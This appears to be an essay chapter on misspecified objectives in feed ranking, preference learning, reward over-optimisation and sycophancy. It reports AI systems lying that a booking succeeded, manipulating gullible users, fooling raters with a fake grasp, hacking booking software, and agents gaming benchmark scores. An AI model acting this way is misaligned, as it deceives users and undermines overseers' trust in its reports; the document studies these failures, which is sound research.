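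Adam Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* that the change would make the feed more about connecting with people and less about "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but that the time would be more valuable.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report how the company scored interactions:

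| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. At 30 points per comment, the calm post from the earlier example would score 0.40 and the angry one 1.54, before any multiplier.

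The company took some care in picking the weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, the television station KVIA reported. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But such a survey measures how people value comments before publishers start competing for them.

Publishers did start competing. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt they had to make bad content or underperform. One divisive BuzzFeed post about white people had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent because of the new algorithm.

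Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since the change had cost BuzzFeed traffic and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm rather than itself for its tone. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common in reshared posts. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, which is true but doesn't show that the ranking had no effect.

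The change partly worked by the company's internal measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. Yet in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook revised its feed-ranking formula in stages. From 2017, emoji reactions counted five times as much as likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might encourage spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to the excerpt in Machine Learning Times. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a reaction's value as between 0 and 2 points by September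 2020. Facebook eventually set the value of an angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog note on the Post's report.

Other revisions concerned what should count as an interaction. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists internal documents that include a plan to stop counting bullying and excessive comments, and a discussion of whether a sticker in a comment should earn fewer points.

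### What Twitter users wanted to see

The internal documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's employees believed, but we can't use them to separate the effect of ranking from everything else happening in politics. Milli and colleagues tested ranking directly on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first to each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order.

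The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own earlier experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. This is direct evidence that engagement was a poor measure of what users wanted, though only for politics; for other subjects it seems to have been a tolerable proxy.

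The increase in hostility is also relevant to harm to others, but Milli and colleagues studied each feed at a single moment, so they could not tell whether readers' feelings lasted. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content these users saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Many people took this as evidence that ranking matters little for politics.

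Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had used the chronological feed beforehand.

When these people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12. Of those who switched, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on political views. That experiment had about three times as many participants, so sample size is unlikely to explain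 the null result. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed promoted conservative activists, and users followed some of them and kept following them after the ranking stopped. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

This is some of the best evidence that a deployed feed can change its users in a lasting way. The experiment does not show that the system promoted those accounts in order to make users easier to engage, so it is not evidence of Russell's mechanism. It does weaken the reassuring reading of the 2020 experiments, which tested only what happens when the ranking stops.

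### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm but changed the order of the posts. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with changes to the feed on the last seven.

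Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer of these hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each effect equals about three years of change in American attitudes. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys within the feed, but this effect had disappeared by the end of the study.

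Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, which is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to adopt the change. However, people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of posts, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, and the study was too small to establish whether this gap was due to chance.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and moved insults down. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

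Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one marginally significant result could be due to chance, though Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes this less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones, so the full effect might be larger.

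Both experiments mainly concern harm to others, and the second shows that reducing that harm can worsen the user's own experience. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, but its users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues don't know why. The added items may have displaced posts that people valued, or reading the news may often be unpleasant.

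None of these experiments could measure how publishers and politicians would react if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. Facebook's experience suggests that this reaction can matter a great deal.

### Extreme videos on YouTube

The best-known claim about recommendations changing users is that YouTube led people step by step towards extremism. Quanta Magazine repeats one researcher's account of watching footage of Trump rallies and then getting recommendations for white supremacist rants. She noticed the same escalation in harmless subjects, where videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

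Later studies found less support for this than many people expected. Milli and colleagues cite several that found people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions. YouTube also cites such research, and says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average than others.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that the recommender routinely radicalises ordinary viewers. But YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, so later data can't show how the earlier system behaved. A subscription is also weak evidence that a viewer chose a channel independently, since an earlier recommendation may have led to it, as seems to have happened with the activist accounts on X.

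### Surveys, stated preferences and controls

Because viewers' behaviour can be misread, YouTube asks some of them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent watching as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't respond, so YouTube uses a model to predict how each viewer would have answered, and checks the predictions against real answers held back from training. Predicted satisfaction is still a proxy, but a designer would probably rather optimise it than minutes watched.

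Ranking videos by user satisfaction doesn't account for harm to others. YouTube notes that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the earth is flat. It therefore has trained evaluators judge videos, uses a model to extend their judgements to all videos, and overrides the ranking accordingly. The company reports that in 2019 this cut by 70 per cent the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This approach also means that the company's guidelines determine what counts as harmful.

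Milli and colleagues tried ranking by stated preferences alone, selecting the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that user had rated. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

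User controls also let people state their preferences. YouTube viewers can remove a recommendation, choose topics or pause their watch history. These controls help people who know what is wrong with their feeds and take the trouble to fix it, but most people keep the default settings. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76 per cent used X's default ranked feed, although a chronological feed was available in another tab.

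For systems that change their users, Russell suggests learning people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone might be glad if a music course changed her taste, but object if a system changed it to get more clicks. A platform could in principle ask about this in advance. Answers given afterwards would be harder to rely on, because the system would already have changed the person giving them.

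### Whose goal is misspecified?

An objective can be misspecified only relative to someone's expectations, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition. A feed involves at least three parties: the reader, the company and everyone the reader affects. A formula that serves the company well may be misspecified for the reader. That would be a conflict of interest rather than a coding mistake, and better methods for specifying goals would not resolve it.

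Some cases look like mistakes even from the company's point of view. Facebook reportedly lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. YouTube found that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent more time on X with the alternative rankings. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has found the best trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business.

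Cases are more revealing when a company knows about a problem but would have to give something up to fix it. Facebook's algorithm gave extra credit to posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. Tests showed that reducing this credit for civic and health posts limited false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not want to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's interaction metric, according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz. By then the formula was doing roughly what Zuckerberg wanted, but it conflicted with other people's goals. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, so its priorities were not fixed.

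A court case has since raised the same question about intent. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June, the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026; Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

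According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. If that is right, the objective was not misspecified from Meta's point of view. But the verdict is under appeal, concerns one plaintiff, and covers the design of the services as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much harm came from the ranking formula.

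Liability gives a company a financial reason to reduce harm that its ranking formula leaves out. Legislators have also tried to restrict the ranking directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, limit feeds that use a minor's personal data unless a parent consents. A platform can comply by showing posts in chronological order. If the results from adults on X apply to teenagers, a chronological feed would help teenagers who have never used a ranked feed more than those who already follow accounts that a ranked feed recommended.

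## Objectives learned from people's judgements

The designer of a feed has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, which can't be determined from click records. The designer could instead show people pairs of results, ask which they prefer, and have a computer find a formula that fits their answers. This is easier for people than writing an objective, because most of them can recognise a good backflip, for example, without being able to define one.

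### Choosing between two clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) made this idea work with modern neural networks. The agent starts by acting at random in a simulated world or a video game. A program cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows them to a person in pairs. She picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A typical answer takes three to five seconds.

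A neural network called a reward model then learns to predict her choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number, *r̂*, and the method assumes that her choice depends on the totals:

*P*(she prefers A to B) = exp(Σ*r̂*(A)) / [exp(Σ*r̂*(A)) + exp(Σ*r̂*(B))]

If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 1, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 88 per cent. If she chooses B, training adjusts the network to bring the two totals closer together. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Raters make careless mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted chance from 88 per cent to 84 per cent.

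Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. A rater compares some clips of the agent's new behaviour, and these comparisons improve the reward model. Raters saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 choices nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices for each game. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car.

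The method is most useful for goals that have no ready-made score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers made those choices themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the result with a less elegant backflip produced by a formula that took two hours to write.

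Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the human feedback at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, which led to very long rallies. Because the early clips all came from an agent that was still a beginner, the reward model had learned only part of what makes a good player.

### A hand in front of the camera

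In another experiment, a simulated robot had to grasp an object while people judged its performance from video. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

The cleaning robot gets a perfect score by closing its eyes so that it can't see the mess, while the grasping robot interfered with the raters' view instead of its own. The raters answered honestly, but they judged the grasp by how it looked from one angle. A reward model that predicted every one of their choices would therefore still have rewarded the trick.

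### Too much of a learned reward

Even when raters see everything, a reward model only approximates their judgement, and a system that searches hard for high scores will find outputs that the model scores higher than the raters would. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge enormous numbers of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to choose between pairs of answers from a chatbot, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised the chatbot's answers against a small model and checked the quality with the gold one.

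The simplest way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, true quality followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

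| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The small model's score rises with each row of the table. The chosen answer's true quality peaks when it is picked from 150 answers, and by 24 million it is no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, true quality rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

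Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which is surprising given that more capable agents often exploit hand-written rewards more. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour worked much like stopping training earlier. It limited the damage but did not improve the quality available at any given distance from that behaviour, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

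Some newer methods, including direct preference optimisation, train on people's choices without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their results follow much the same curve when GPT-4 judges the answers, and that correcting for the length of answers did not help.

More feedback helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is large enough not to be the limit, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000,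 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that developers should increase *K* with the logarithm of *M*.

The measurements fitted this closely, even when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the choices. The logarithm of *M* fitted nearly as well as the square root of that logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The labels again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with real people to future work.

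Developers can also collect new judgements as the system changes, which would have helped in Pong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

True quality does not have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant does no harm, because it ranks every answer correctly. Gao and colleagues show that true quality also keeps rising, only more slowly, if true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. True quality falls only with worse errors, such as the publisher's rare but enormous ones, or errors that grow with whatever the system learns to do more of.

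Accuracy can also begin to fall almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning answered 42 of 84 test questions correctly at the first checkpoint and 28 at the third, while its proxy reward rose. Over the whole of training, it went from right to wrong on 141 of a larger set of 320 questions, and from wrong to right on 4. Meanwhile, its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

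### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a product involved GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

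OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

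That explanation is plausible, since people tend to reward agreement. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part", so the thumbs data is only a suspected cause.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

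The trial with users was a weak check because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, which is close to what the new signal had rewarded. A model that had learned to win users' approval would therefore do well in the trial. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on that approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In a second account three days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a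 release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before this episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what a model learns when users' approval is its only reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They used the simulated users' reactions to label especially good conversations thumbs-up and especially bad ones thumbs-down, then retrained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the cycle.

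In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

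Most people would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the users gullible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A test that averages results over all users would barely detect this behaviour.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language as they had before training, and when 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not differ.

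Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The filtering often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from lying about success. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

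The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which harmful choices turn out pleasantly for the user, is unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. But their conclusion requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is easy to believe. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) with human evaluators, in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

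Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. The model normally has no information about the rater who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### A written reward as evidence

People's choices are evidence about what they want, and so is a formula that a designer has written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the formula as evidence instead of obeying it literally. The robot infers what the designer might have wanted, given that she wrote the formula with certain situations in mind.

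In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she leaves lava out of her formula. Suppose each square of dirt subtracts 1 point and lava subtracts nothing. The short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt. A robot that follows the formula literally scores −3 on the short route and −8 on the long one, so it drives into the lava.

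A robot that uses inverse reward design considers where Alice tested her formula. There was no lava there, so she would have seen the same behaviour whether her formula gave lava −100, 0 or +100 points. The robot therefore can't infer from the 0 what she wants it to do about lava.

| Route | If lava is worth −100 | If 0 | If +100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −103 | −3 | 97 | −3 | −103 |
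| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Even when the robot is uncertain about its objective, it still takes the short route if it judges each route by its average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it compare the routes' worst cases, and it then takes the longer route.

To put this into mathematics, they assume that a designer is likely to write a formula to the extent that it works well where she tests it:

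*P*(written formula | intended goal) ∝ exp(*βV*)

Here *V* is how much the resulting behaviour is worth to her in the test environment, and *β* measures how good she is at writing formulas. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the formula what goals she may have had.

The same reasoning would help the woman with the 20 m² room. If the designer had tested his formula in a simulator where furniture could slide around the room but not leave it, the formula's high score for an empty room would not be evidence that anyone wants the bed in the hallway, so a cautious robot would leave it where it is.

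In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned like this avoided lava far more often than robots that followed their objectives literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. They also coped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed in every test but disagreed about some new squares. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Results were worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target.

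The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Their method also needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the right one, and it assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones.

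### Errors in the model of the person

Anca Dragan, who helped develop inverse reward design and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has since emphasised the last of these assumptions. Any method that infers goals from what people do needs a model of how they choose. If that model is wrong, the inferred goal will be wrong too, so the misspecification originates in the model of the person rather than in the reward.

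Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines asking an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces another guest's name with hers. She sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs-up, but would not have done so if she had known how the system got it. Someone with an addiction may likewise reward an answer that feeds it, although on reflection he wants to quit.

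More data does not correct this kind of error. Suppose that a rater would prefer a true answer to a convincing false one 90 per cent of the time if she could check the facts. She can't, so she picks the false one 60 per cent of the time. Under Christiano and colleagues' formula, the false answer then scores 0.41 points higher than the true one, when it should score 2.2 points lower. The reward model's estimate is more precise after a million comparisons than after ten, but it is still wrong, because averaging removes random slips and not an error that is in every sample.

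A wrong assumption about which options people considered has similar effects. A woman may drive the long way to work because she has never heard of a new bridge. A system that assumes she compared every route will infer that she dislikes bridges or enjoys long drives.

A system that stays uncertain about the reward makes fewer mistakes of this sort. If raters like answers with a few emojis, for example, it would not conclude that they want emojis everywhere. But Dragan points out that it will still draw the wrong conclusions if the feedback is systematically biased.

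A system could allow for the rater's bias if it knew what the bias was. It can't learn this from her choices alone, because she would make the same choices if she really did prefer convincing falsehoods. Someone has to provide other evidence, for example by letting her check the facts or asking her again a month later.

Moving the error from the formula to people's judgements may still be progress. A designer who writes formulas by hand can make a new mistake in each one, whereas researchers can study once how people misjudge things and use the results in many tasks. In the grasping experiment, for example, researchers added the white lines to give people better information about depth, which they judge badly on a flat screen.

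### Automated repairs for measured failures

Once researchers can measure a failure such as sycophancy, AI systems can help to reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failures, one at a time, in small open models. They define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and the agents worked on it in Qwen3.5-2B.

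Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Nearly all of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user.

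For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The improvements mostly held up in longer conversations with an automated auditor and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

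Some agents gamed the scores, much like the coding agents that cheated on faulty tests. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results.

The agents succeeded partly because they had several different benchmarks for each failure. When they worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, as Goodhart's law would predict. Even several benchmarks are still a proxy for how a model treats real users. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

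The approach also depends on measuring the right behaviour. A model can stop giving in to users on questions of fact and still fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse, as GPT-4o did. The agents would have found little to improve in Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which misled only gullible users, because its scores on the sycophancy benchmarks already looked normal. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem for the same reason. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of systems is likely to have, so that researchers can write the tests in advance.

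## Whether a machine that understands ordinary language closes the gap

The woman with the 20 m² room no longer needs a designer to write her a formula. She can type "arrange the furniture nicely" to a language model, which is very unlikely to suggest putting the sofa on the bed.

Many people conclude that the classic examples are out of date. They reason that the machines in those examples do harm because they take a formula or a wish literally, whereas current models understand what people mean, including much of what people leave out. They also assume that a machine that understands what people mean will act on it. If all of this is true, the enchanted broom and the paperclip machine are warnings about a kind of machine that engineers no longer build.

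The assumption that machines take instructions literally fits the thought experiments better than the observed cases. The boat-racing agent and Facebook's ranking system were each given a number to maximise rather than a written instruction, so a better understanding of English would not have changed their objectives. It is hard to dispute that current models understand most everyday requests. Most of the disagreement is about whether understanding a request leads a model to act on it.

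### Behaviour that nobody can write down

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a careful version of the objection more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said the thought experiments take an English sentence and imagine an agent that single-mindedly carries out a literal reading of it, and he could not see how anyone would end up with such an agent. He argued that a system trained on records of people responding to requests would learn common-sense responses, because those are the ones people give. If people rated the system's responses instead, they would reward the sensible ones. The exception he could think of was a system trained on films whose characters horribly misinterpret requests.

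He also doubted that a goal is hard to teach just because it is hard to write down. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a face, yet engineers have trained systems to do it.

His main example is a house-cleaning robot that a designer trains in simulation with a reward for reducing dust. The robot throws away valuable objects because they are dusty and rips open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. The designer tries to add a term to the reward specifying which objects belong in the bin, but finds that no simple line of code can distinguish them from the objects worth keeping.

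Garfinkel argued that the designer would not then sell the robot. A company that wants people to let its robot into their homes first needs a way to teach it what cleaning involves, perhaps by having people rate its work or by letting it watch a person clean. On this view, the techniques for giving machines the right goals are a bottleneck for building useful machines at all. In the classic arguments, by contrast, machines become more intelligent independently of progress on these techniques, which researchers are racing to develop. Garfinkel thought people would see the cushions in shreds long before they had built a "superintelligent dust destroyer".

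He replied similarly to arguments that most possible goals would be disastrous, pointing out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave a window open. With twelve windows, 4,095 of the 4,096 combinations have at least one open, yet engineers reliably build aeroplanes with all of them closed. This is a fair criticism of any proof, such as Cross and colleagues', that shows only that a disastrous objective exists near the right one.

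Garfinkel himself pointed out a weakness in his argument. A city-planning system trained with better techniques might behave roughly as a human planner would and still be slightly wrong, in ways that nobody notices because the effects of a plan are hard to judge. He called this an "unhappy valley". Facebook's ranking formula and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o support his caveat. Both reached enormous numbers of people because they seemed good enough to release. His argument works well for obvious failures, such as a machine wrecking a house in front of its owner, but not for faults that users enjoy or can't see.

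### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

The usual reply to the objection is that a machine can know what people want without pursuing it, as a con man does. Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared such a machine to a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) reviewed what MIRI's researchers had written and found that the slogan is easy to misread. Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the objective its makers gave it, but not about what they meant by it. Barnett points out that a person can fail to do what you intended because your instructions don't capture it or because the person doesn't want to obey. He argues that MIRI expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that GPT-4 made capturing intentions look much easier. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did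 what users intended rather than what they literally said.

Barnett claims that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that it did so in text anyone could read. He does not claim that it cared about human values. A developer could still use such a model to score outcomes, which the designer of the broom had no way to do. Barnett did not expect the next few generations of AI to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

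Defenders of current systems go further and say that "knows but doesn't care" describes only a model whose training is unfinished. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it to carry out requests as people intend them, with the aim of making it pursue what people want.

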